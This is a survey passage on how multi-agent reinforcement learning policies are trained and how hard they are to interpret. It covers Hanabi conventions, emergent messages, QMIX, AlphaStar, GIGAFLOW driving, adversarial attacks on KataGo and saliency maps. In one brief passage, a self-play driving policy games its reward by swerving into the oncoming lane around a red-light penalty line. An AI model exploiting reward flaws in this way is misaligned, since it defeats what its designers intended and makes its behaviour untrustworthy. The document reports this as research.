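Forkel and colleagues prove, for an idealised policy stored as a table, that a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy, though not necessarily a good one. In the lever game, two players who pull all ten levers about equally often will value the 0.9 lever at 0.09 and the others at 0.10, so the bonus steers them away from the only sensible choice. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn.

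The agents paired in all these tests were trained separately but with the same method. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this inflates the scores. They trained Yokai agents with 22 implementations of Other-Play and kept the 11 that produced competent players. Separately trained agents averaged 4.89 points when paired within an implementation and 4.85 when paired across implementations. The details of the code therefore seem to matter little, at least for Other-Play in Yokai.

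Agents cooperate much less well with partners whose conventions were chosen by a different method. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired agents trained with the large bonus with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions used by human players. The agents scored 24.43 with agents from separate runs of the same training, but 4.41 with the bot. The bot scores 21.05 with itself. These scores count a game as zero if the team loses all its lives. Closing the gap between training runs therefore makes a convention reproducible without making it familiar to outsiders or possible for them to guess. *The Convention Gap* (2026) concludes from earlier work that scores among AI agents need not predict how well they cooperate with people.

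Chirra and colleagues also tried putting the convention into words. They gave language models a written description of the human conventions and two hours to write and test a Hanabi-playing program. The best programs scored 20.25 with the bot. Their conventions are there to read in the code, but they reached only about 22 points with their own copies, against more than 24 for the networks. The researchers then trained a network by self-play with an additional term in its objective:

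L = L(self-play) + 0.2 × L(imitation)

The second term penalises the network when it gives a low probability to the move the program would have made. The best of these hybrids scored 24.28 with its training partners, 24.14 with partners it had not trained with and 21.97 with the bot. An analyst can compare the hybrid with the program's written text, whereas a convention that arose by accident has no such text. The text explains the hybrid only in part, because the network can depart from the program wherever self-play rewards it for doing so, and the scores do not show where it does.

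### Partners that change during training

Against Pong's fixed opponent, an action has one correct value for a given policy. When the other agents are also learning, that value can change as their policies change. A player who always pulls lever 4 earns 0.2 points on average while the partner pulls it a fifth of the time, and 0.9 once the partner pulls it nine times in ten. An agent's expected return can therefore shift because others update their policies, even if its own policy and the rules of the environment stay fixed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats this as the defining difficulty of multi-agent learning. The usual guarantees that training will converge then no longer hold. Wong and colleagues call this the moving-target problem, because the best policy moves whenever the other agents' policies do.

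Learning alongside other agents also makes the trained policy harder to explain. Each weight update was a response to how the other agents behaved at that point in training, and a habit may persist after the behavior that made it useful has changed. A robot might keep to the left because a teammate used to cut across on the right, long after the teammate has stopped doing so. A developer who has saved only the final weights has no record of the teammate's earlier behavior and can only guess why the robot keeps left.

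Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how closely policies fit the particular agents they trained with. In their game of laser tag, two players move around a grid and see only the area nearby, mostly in front of them. A player earns a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. The researchers trained several pairs separately with the same algorithm, then swapped players between pairs. On one map, the average reward fell by 34.2 per cent. Because the players are rivals, this shows that policies can depend on familiar opponents as well as familiar teammates. The problem got worse as the players saw less of their surroundings. To reduce it, the researchers trained each policy against a mixture of others, an approach that large-scale self-play takes much further.

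As with the shortcut in Pong, training scores do not reveal this dependence, but a change of partner does.

### Private views and memory

In Hanabi, the player who gives a hint and the player who receives it see different cards, so neither player's observation alone fully explains why the hint makes sense. An analyst can compare the two observations, but must then track which facts each policy had and what each could have inferred from the other's earlier moves.

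Many multi-agent policies also have a recurrent memory, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here *o* is the new observation and *h* is the memory, from which the policy chooses its action. If one of the robots in cooperative navigation had such a memory, it might receive the same 18 numbers in two episodes but go left in one and right in the other, because in the first a teammate had been heading for the right-hand target a few steps earlier. Someone who examined only the current observation could not tell the two cases apart.

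An agent's memory can hold a description of its partner. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. The partners differed in how fast they could do each of the two jobs, and the agent could tell its partner which job to do. The agent was not given its partner's speed and was rewarded only for soup.

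The researchers then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the memory's numbers, to predict each partner's speed. At the start of an episode the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data, but they improved as the agent watched its partner work. The probes did best on agents that had trained with many partners, and much worse on agents that could not influence what the partner did. A probe's success does not prove that the policy uses the information, but the agents' behaviour suggests that it does. Agents trained with varied partners more consistently gave each partner the job it was faster at, and they delivered more soup than agents without memory.

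Without memory, each decision would depend only on what is in view, but the team would not necessarily be easier to understand. Forkel and colleagues found that memoryless Hanabi agents needed a much larger bonus before strangers could play together. They suggest that an agent that remembers only its latest observation has trouble working out what its partner's actions mean, so the pair has to pack its information into very specialised conventions.

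Agents without a message channel can also influence each other through their positions. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, studied teams of pursuers that chase a faster evader and can observe only positions. By his measure, the better-coordinated teams exchanged up to 0.375 bits of information per time step, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The figure rose as the pursuers became slower relative to the evader and had to coordinate more closely. But the measure is based on a statistical association between the pursuers' behaviour, and some association would arise anyway because they all react to the same evader. To show that one agent's move caused another's, a researcher has to change the first move and see whether the second changes. The same problem arises with explicit messages, where researchers have studied it more thoroughly.

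### Messages with no fixed meaning

Forkel and colleagues analyse a game that shows that a learned message means little on its own. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off. Bob sees only the light and guesses the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. "On" for cat and "off" for dog works perfectly, and so does the reverse. If Alice uses one code and Bob the other, they lose 10 points every time. Alice can also give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees 7 points without a code, but agents that train together have no reason to do this. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the light or Alice's network which animal Bob will guess.

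Agents may also exchange messages without communicating. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where the messages change what the receiver does. Most measures in use at the time detected only signalling.

Their experiment used two agents with partly conflicting interests. In each round, both saw a new random table of payoffs, exchanged messages from a small vocabulary and then chose their actions at the same time. In the smallest version, each agent had two actions and four possible messages. One agent seemed to announce its moves, because its message helped to predict its next action. The mutual information between the two was 0.202, where zero would mean that the message revealed nothing about the action.

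The researchers then trained new agents whose messages were replaced with random ones before delivery, so no message could be useful. The score was 0.198, almost the same as before. To test listening directly, they ran the normally trained agents through 1,000 games and tried every possible message in each, keeping everything else fixed. In 89.3 per cent of games, the influence on the receiver's choice was within 2 per cent of the minimum, which is its value when messages have no effect. The share was 97.9 per cent with four actions and 99.9 per cent with eight.

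The apparent announcements came from the design of the network. The same hidden layers fed both the action and the message. During training, those layers came to group situations by the best action, so the messages were grouped by action too, even when the researchers left the message output untrained. When they gave messages a separate network, the score fell to 0.028. The receiver did not need the messages, since it could predict the other agent's move about as well from the payoffs.

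Lowe and colleagues use tiny games and do not claim that this happens often. But their experiment shows that a team cannot be explained just by tabulating the message each agent sends in each situation and assuming that its partners act on it. To test whether partners respond to messages, it is better to substitute one familiar message for another than to cut the channel after training, because the network has never received a blank message.

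Even when a message affects the receiver, the two agents may interpret it differently. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) studies agents that succeed without a shared interpretation, and observes that most studies do not check for one as long as the agents coordinate. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) presents an algorithm that extracts recurring patterns from agents' messages, and notes that interpreting these messages has received little study.

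Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, went further and translated agents' codes into natural language, using machine translation methods that don't need existing translations to learn from. The codes came from referential games, in which a speaker has to tell a listener which item is the target. Codes were easier to translate when the items were varied. When the items were very similar, the agents developed codes narrowly suited to telling them apart, which could still be translated but were harder to interpret. A fluent translation may also be plausible but unfaithful, because it does not establish what the listener does with the message. Poupart and colleagues suggest using causal interventions to find this out, and expect that decoding may otherwise be limited to finding patterns and matching similar messages across agents.

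*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) examines a code that demonstrably helps a simulated vehicle reach its goal. Over 25 training runs, the messages carried nearly as much information about the direction in which the vehicle had to steer (a score of 0.167) as about the sector in which the goal lay (0.176). They also carried a little about distance (0.021) and elapsed time (0.011). A message therefore combined the goal's location with a steering direction, so a dictionary with one plain word per message would misdescribe the code.

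The paper's theory predicts that the best codes differ only in their labels, as Alice and Bob's two codes do, so relabelling one team's messages should make them readable to another team. The researchers tested all 600 ordered pairings of the 25 runs and found no relabelling that worked. They attribute this to the learned codes falling short of the best possible ones in different ways. An analyst who deciphers one team's code would therefore have to start again with the next, even if the same algorithm had trained both teams on the same task.

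## How multi-agent training is scaled and made robust, and what each technique hides

Ten agents with ten actions each have 10¹⁰ (ten billion) joint actions. A table with one action value per joint action would fill 40 gigabytes at four bytes per value, and it would cover only one situation. An eleventh agent would make the table ten times larger. If each agent instead keeps its own list of ten values, the team needs only 100 values for that situation, and each additional agent adds ten.

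Listing each agent's actions separately takes less computation than listing every joint action, but the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. Schroeder de Witt (2021), in *Coordination and Communication in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes that agents trained independently can express fewer team policies than agents trained jointly. Most practical methods combine joint and independent learning. They use components or training partners that are removed before the agents are deployed, so the finished policy alone does not fully show why the agents behave as they do.

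### One network for every agent

The simplest saving is parameter sharing, in which all agents run copies of one network. In cooperative navigation, three separate policy networks contain 17,103 weights and biases in total, while one shared network contains 5,701. Each robot feeds its own 18 numbers into the shared network and gets its own action back, and training adjusts the shared weights using all three robots' experience. The driving agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) also share one network, and each of up to 64 vehicles in a scenario acts on its own view. According to *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), training a single policy for all vehicles saves compute time and memory.

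Sharing weights leaves an analyst with one network to study, but it makes the agents' roles harder to find. If the second of three separately trained robots always guards the left-hand target, that habit is somewhere in the second robot's weights. In a shared network, the same weights produce every robot's behaviour, and roles come only from differences in what the robots observe. Two robots with identical observations get identical action probabilities, so designers often add a label to the input, such as 1, 0, 0 for the first of three robots, which adds 192 weights to the first layer. An analyst can swap two robots' labels to see whether they swap roles, but has to run the policy to find out, because no line of code assigns the roles.

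A label can also describe an agent's body or its preferences. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to control cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and blocks the actions that each type cannot take.

### Splitting the team's value

Value factorisation trains a team value but builds it from separate values that the agents can use on their own. The simplest version is VDN, short for value decomposition networks, which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017. It uses a sum:

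Q_team = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

Each agent's network receives that agent's observations and outputs one value per action. During training, the algorithm adds up the values of the actions the agents took and adjusts all the networks so that the sum better predicts the team's return. After training, each agent takes the action to which its network assigns the highest value. A sum is largest when every term is largest, so ten agents with ten actions each can find the highest-valued of their ten billion joint actions by choosing separately.

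Training constrains only the sum of the separate values. Adding 2 to all of the first robot's values and subtracting 2 from all of the second's leaves the sum and both robots' choices unchanged. A robot with a value of 5 therefore did not necessarily contribute more than one with a value of 3. Shapley values, which the next section covers, define an agent's share less arbitrarily.

QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the sum with a small mixing network. This network receives the agents' values, and its weights depend on the full state of the game, including information that no single agent has. It can therefore give one agent's value more weight in some situations than in others. The only restriction is that the team value must never fall when one agent's value rises:

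∂Q_team / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX keeps the agents' separate choices consistent with the team's best joint action. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested it on a set of small StarCraft II battles that they built for the purpose, in which each unit is a separate agent. After training, the agents no longer use the mixing network, which combined their individual values into a value for the team. Each agent is left with a list of values that shows which action it prefers. The size of the gap between two of these values means little without the network, which determined how that gap affected the team's value.

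The restriction also rules out some tasks. Suppose two robots can lift a crate, wait or recharge. They earn 8 if both lift and nothing if neither does. If only one lifts, the crate falls and they lose 12.

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 recharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 lifts** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 recharges** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

When robot 2 lifts, robot 1 does better by lifting (8) than by waiting (−12), so its value for lifting must be higher. When robot 2 waits, robot 1 does better by waiting (0) than by lifting (−12), so its value for waiting must be higher. Robot 1 chooses without knowing what robot 2 is about to do, so it has only one value for each action, and these values cannot meet both requirements. QMIX therefore cannot represent this table, and neither can VDN, since a sum also obeys the restriction.

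If the robots try all nine combinations equally often, VDN's best-fitting sum ranks each robot's actions by their average payoff. Lifting averages −5.3 and waiting averages −4, so both robots avoid lifting and earn 0 when they could have earned 8. Son, Kim and colleagues tested these payoffs in *QTRAN* (2019), and the robots earned 0 with both VDN and QMIX. An analyst who saw that robot 1 rates lifting below waiting might conclude that lifting is a bad idea. But the low rating comes from the form of the equation, which the list of trained values does not show.

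### Critics that are absent when the agents act

Methods with a separate actor and critic can avoid this restriction because the actor chooses the action, so they don't need to find the critic's highest value. A central critic also stays manageable as the team grows. In cooperative navigation with ten robots and ten targets, each robot's observation has 60 numbers, up from 18, so a MADDPG critic receives 600 numbers and ten actions. The critic's input grows with the square of the number of robots, whereas each new robot multiplies the number of joint actions by five.

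MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, uses a simpler critic. It receives information about the whole team and estimates V(s), the expected return from the current situation, without receiving the actions. In its simplest form, the algorithm then scores what just happened as follows:

advantage = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the next situation. Suppose the critic estimates −20 for the robots' current positions, the team receives a reward of −1.7, and the estimate for the new positions is −17. With a discount factor of 0.95, the advantage is −1.7 − 16.15 + 20 = 2.15. The step went better than expected, so training makes the actions just taken more likely. If the robots share the same reward and critic input, they all get this advantage of 2.15, including one that was drifting away from every target. Yu, Velu and colleagues reported in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent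 Games* (2021) that MAPPO nevertheless matched or beat more complicated methods on several standard tests.

A central critic can teach an actor habits that the actor's own observations do not explain. A delivery robot might slow down at a particular corner because, during training, other robots often came round it. The critic had every robot's position and gave low values to situations in which two robots approached the corner at speed. The robot cannot detect anything behind the corner, so someone who compares its observations with its actions after training sees it slow down in front of an empty space.

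Developers can save the critic and query it, which may give them a good idea of what training discouraged. But the finished policy does not use the critic's estimates to make decisions, so an explanation based on them may misrepresent why the policy acts as it does. In GIGAFLOW, a driving system described below, the critic and the policy respond to different things.

### Leagues of opponents

Self-play automatically makes training harder as an agent improves, because its opponents improve too. But an agent that plays only against its current copy can forget how to beat older strategies, or cycle through the same strategies as in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers often address this by training agents against a population of different policies, as Lanctot and colleagues did to make their laser-tag players less dependent on one opponent. Two systems from 2019 used versions of this method on a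 very large scale.

AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues built at DeepMind, played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player commands an army. It first learned to imitate human games, then trained for 44 days in a league. The league began with three main agents, one for each of the game's species, and nine "exploiters", some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. Regularly saved copies of these agents brought the league to nearly 900 players. The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players on the game's official server.

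OpenAI Five, described by Berner, Brockman and colleagues, played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five heroes. Each hero on its team ran a copy of the same network. About 80 per cent of its training games were against its current version and the rest against older ones. After ten months, it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none in a version with a restricted choice of heroes. It then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 public games.

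| System | Size of network | Input | Training | Opponents or partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 139 million weights, of which 55 million are used in play | lists of units and their properties, plus a coarse map | 44 days, after imitation of human games | league of nearly 900 saved players |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | 159 million weights | about 16,000 values taken from the game | ten months, about 45,000 years of play | current and past versions of itself |
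| GIGAFLOW (2025) | 6 million weights | positions, speeds, lanes and signals | under ten days, about 9,500 years of driving | up to 150 road users per world, all run by one network |

Training in a league makes a policy harder to beat, but it also makes it harder to reconstruct how the policy came to behave as it does. An odd early scouting move may be useless against most opponents but necessary against a strategy that one exploiter found weeks before the end of training. To test that explanation, researchers would need the saved exploiter or a new opponent with the same strategy. The league does contain information about the main agents' faults, in the networks that beat them and the recordings of those games, but someone would still have to watch the games and describe what went wrong.

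### Driving learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

The same approach has moved from games to simulated traffic. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple that runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Each world has up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by the same network. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and more than a trillion steps, and uses no recorded human driving.

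To keep the traffic varied, the researchers give each road user its own size, handling and reward weights. One driver may be penalised heavily for collisions and lightly for running red lights, and another the reverse. The network receives these settings only for the road user it is controlling, so it has to handle drivers whose priorities it cannot observe. The simulator also stretches, shears and flips its eight maps, which have 136 kilometres of road in total.

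The resulting policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On one, Waymax, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. The researchers examined every collision and judged that in five of them the policy was at fault and could have avoided the crash. In a separate test, they made the simulation less noisy and set every driver to prioritise safety, and the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For reference, they mention that human drivers in the United States travel about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The two figures are not really comparable, since all the other drivers in the simulation were copies of the same cautious policy.

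GIGAFLOW's network receives structured input: points along the lanes and road edges, stop lines, traffic lights, and the size, position, direction and speed of nearby road users. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also received named quantities from their games. These three systems are hard to interpret because of how they were trained and how their networks compute, but they avoid the added problem of finding a ball or a car in a grid of pixels. Despite its enormous amount of training, GIGAFLOW's network is only about three and a half times the size of the 2015 Atari network.

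Structured input makes some tests easy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed one road user at a time and measured the change in the policy's action probabilities and in the critic's estimate. The policy and the critic sometimes responded to different road users. When a speeding car approaches a queue at a red light, the critic's estimate may fall because the scene is more dangerous, while the policy's action stays the same because the driver can do nothing about it. The researchers can also change the reward weights at the input without retraining, and a driver with a lower red-light weight is more likely to run red lights. This control is more direct than any the pixel-based Atari agents offered, but it does not show how the network turns the weight into a decision.

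Very large-scale self-play takes more computation when policies learn from camera-like images. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, found that reinforcement learning directly from pixels took too much computation with networks of the size they wanted. They first trained a small teacher by self-play on structured input. A larger student then drove every car in the simulation from simple rendered images, while the teacher supplied the trajectory it would have followed from each situation. Finally, they adapted the student's image-processing part to real camera data. The student averaged 38.5 on HUGSIM, a photorealistic driving test, slightly above the 38.1 of the best competing method, which had learned from human trajectories. The student combines the opacity of self-play with that of image input, but developers can compare it with the teacher.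 If the teacher would have braked and the student did not, they can investigate whether the student missed the obstacle or misjudged how to respond.

### Watching a self-play driver for faults

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu tried to build a system like GIGAFLOW for real roads. They trained two networks on a detailed map of their city, each with about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as GIGAFLOW. The one they studied more closely, a transformer, had 57 years of driving experience and scored 29 on a CARLA benchmark, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93. Its collision rate with vehicles and pedestrians was broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's, and much of the difference in score came from running lights, missing stop signs and leaving the route.

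The researchers found the causes of the car's red-light violations by watching recordings. About 84 per cent of the 110 violations arose because CARLA defines a violation differently from the researchers' own simulator. In the rest, the car exploited a flaw in how that simulator penalised crossing a red stop line. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around it. The reward's designers could have noticed this flaw beforehand by reading their code, but they would not have been able to tell from the policy's weights that the car had learned to exploit it.

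A test at junctions shows that good behaviour can mislead observers about what a policy has learned. The researchers set up 63 scenarios in which two cars would collide if neither slowed down, with a stop line in front of the car on the side road. No cars collided, and in 41 per cent of cases the side-road car gave way, which an observer could reasonably have attributed to the stop line. But when the researchers hid the lines from the policy and reran every scenario, the car that gave way changed in only one. The cars had learned to avoid each other, apparently without using the lines. Their reward had no term for stop lines, whereas GIGAFLOW's penalised running stop signs, so GIGAFLOW may well behave differently.

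Some failures involved traffic the policy had not trained with. When it tried to overtake and met an oncoming car run by the benchmark's own program, both cars sometimes braked and stayed stopped because neither would give way. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe the general risk as "effective but alien driving conventions" incompatible with people. They add a little human data to self-play. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards drivers for actions that are likely under a model of human driving. Both approaches should make a car easier for other drivers to predict, but its network remains just as hard to interpret.

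More varied training should also reduce such failures. Wu and colleagues note that GIGAFLOW's traffic contains only learned drivers and stationary obstacles. *TerraZero* adds traffic that follows written rules, construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians, and randomises them in every episode. Its policy came first on two planning benchmarks, including one of rare and difficult interactions. But because the supply of random scenes is effectively unlimited, nobody can list the situations that shaped the policy. If it brakes strangely near roadworks, developers can test it in more generated roadworks, but they cannot look up which training scenes caused the braking.

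### A superhuman Go player with a hidden weakness

"Robust" in these driving results mostly means that failures are rare on average. A stricter meaning concerns the worst case, in which an opponent looks for whatever the policy handles badly. Game theorists measure this by exploitability:

exploitability(π) = (best result any opponent can get against π) − (result under perfect play by both sides)

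If two players take each colour equally often in a game without draws, perfect play gives each a win rate of one half. If an opponent wins 97 per cent of its games against a policy, the policy's exploitability is therefore at least 0.47. It may be higher, because a better opponent may exist.

Go seemed a good place to find a policy with low exploitability. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of visits is roughly the number of positions the search evaluates before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

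In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could see KataGo's outputs for any position but not KataGo's weights. The first version won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game under the computer rules used. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained the adversary again.

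Training the new adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo considered ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. Yet it loses to human amateurs. The adversary starts a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does nothing to save the ring until it is too late.

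For most of such a game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. A member of the team who is a strong Go player studied the adversary's games and copied the method without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. People can therefore understand the weakness quite well in terms of the game, even though they cannot derive it from the network. The same weakness turned up in other strong Go programs.

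KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and amateurs used it every day to analyse their games. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's training, mentions blind spots for specific unusual shapes as a known weakness of otherwise superhuman Go programs, but it does not identify the ring. Once Wang and colleagues had the attack, they compared the network's activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, one with a complete ring and one with a gap. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently to the two positions, and earlier layers showed no comparable difference. Researchers can now look for the cause there, but Wang and colleagues knew which positions to compare only because the adversary had already found the weakness.

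### Retraining against the attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. Within months the original adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. It learned to use a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of games against a May 2023 network with 4,096 visits.

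*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. The first alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, with the defender playing 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. This addressed the suspicion that convolutional layers judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. The table also includes one result from the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, at 65,536 visits against the December 2023 network.

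| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same network | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
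| Same network | ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different fault. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from taking one back. Removing one known weakness is therefore little evidence about whether others remain.

The defences did help. After nine rounds, the separately trained adversary needed less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power to win most games at 512 visits, but it almost always lost when the defender searched eight times as much. Defending against one fixed attack also took little computing, and in the nine-round experiment finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. But the networks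 did not learn the general idea of a ring, even from many examples. The variants look almost the same to a person, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them.

Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that always plays an opponent with its own blind spots is unlikely to explore positions that both misjudge. They suggest training against populations, as AlphaStar did, but did not test whether this would protect a Go program. Finding faults with less computation could also help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for situations that a multi-agent policy handles badly without training a new adversary for each policy.

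By April 2026, KataGo's public training run had produced more than 93 million games, and volunteers had contributed two strong new networks that spring. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo has also released transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often. The updates on KataGo's training site report gains in strength and speed but no results against the ring attack. Earlier networks became stronger but remained vulnerable to it, so finding out whether the latest ones are still vulnerable requires training new adversaries against them.

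## Heat maps and shares of credit

Wang and colleagues had to train a special opponent to find KataGo's weakness. An easier way to study a trained policy is to change one thing at a time and measure how much the outcome changes, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did when they removed individual road users from GIGAFLOW's traffic. Repeating this for every part of an image produces a heat map, usually called a saliency map, and repeating it for every member of a team gives each agent a share of the credit. Both are post-hoc explanations, and their numbers depend on what replaces the missing part or agent.

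### Two ways to draw a saliency map

The gradient method starts with one stack of frames and the network's score for the action it chose. For each of the Atari network's 28,224 input numbers, it calculates how fast that score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter:

saliency of pixel p = |∂(score of the chosen action) / ∂(brightness of p)|

Training software already calculates derivatives of this kind to adjust the weights, so a single backward pass through the network gives all of them. The last step is to colour the pixels with the largest values on a picture of the game.

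A derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose the score rises with the ball's brightness until the brightness reaches 100, then stays level. At a brightness of 200, the derivative is zero, so the map shows nothing there, even though the score would fall sharply if the ball disappeared.

The blur method makes larger changes. It first blurs a copy of the whole picture. It then picks a location and replaces a small patch of the original with the same patch from the blurred copy, so that a ball a few pixels wide more or less dissolves into the background. The network processes the altered picture, and the method compares the new action scores with the old ones:

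saliency of a location = ½ × (sum of the squared changes in the scores)

If the scores for up, stay and down go from 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 to 1.2, 1.4 and 0.5, the saliency is ½ × (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.40. The method then restores the patch and moves to the next location. An 84-by-84-pixel picture has 7,056 locations, and each needs its own run of the network. Saulières notes that researchers applied the blur once per group of five pixels, which took less computation and still gave good maps. They also made separate maps for the policy and for the critic's estimate. Another variant covers a whole object with the background colour.

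Blurring or covering a patch produces a picture the game would never show. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that the network's output may not be well defined for such pictures. A large change in the scores may mean the patch contained something important, or only that the network reacts badly to blur.

Tests of saliency maps run into the same problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews the evidence for image classifiers. In one test, some methods drew similar maps for a trained network and one with scrambled weights. In another, researchers deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest and retrained the classifier, and several methods did little better than a random ranking. Later work found that filling the deleted pixels with a fixed value could distort such tests.

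### From a heat map to a claim about strategy

Even an accurate map shows only which parts of the picture affect the output, but researchers usually want to know what the agent is trying to do. In a set of 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps, all from 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright areas, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims. For two, they changed the picture to see how the agent responded, and for the third they only produced more saliency maps from additional games.

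Some of the claims are hard to test. One is that an agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask how anyone could show that an agent had not "misunderstood" something.

The best-known example of this kind comes from Breakout, where a good player can dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks from above. Atrey and colleagues trained an agent on the game using the 2015 network, and its saliency map was bright around the tunnel, as if the agent had learned to aim there. They then used Toybox, a rebuilt version of the game that lets researchers place every object where they like. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel became less bright when they shifted the bricks left and brighter when they shifted them right. The pattern also changed when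 they mirrored the bricks, and it did not return when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well, even though this kept all three in the same arrangement relative to one another.

The brightness therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so the map doesn't support the claim that the agent aims at tunnels. The claim could still be true, because the researchers measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may have learned to aim at tunnels on one side only.

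Their second case comes from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure. The agent may have used the score to keep its place in a memorised route, since the game plays out the same way every time. To test this, the researchers reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, so the display did affect its play. But the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course in every version. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one of these values were statistically insignificant. The map helped raise the suspicion that the agent relied on the score, but it could not show what the agent used the score for.

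In the third case, enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter on the heat map as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, the relationship between brightness and distance was weak, and its direction differed among the five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04, so the apparent pattern was not real.

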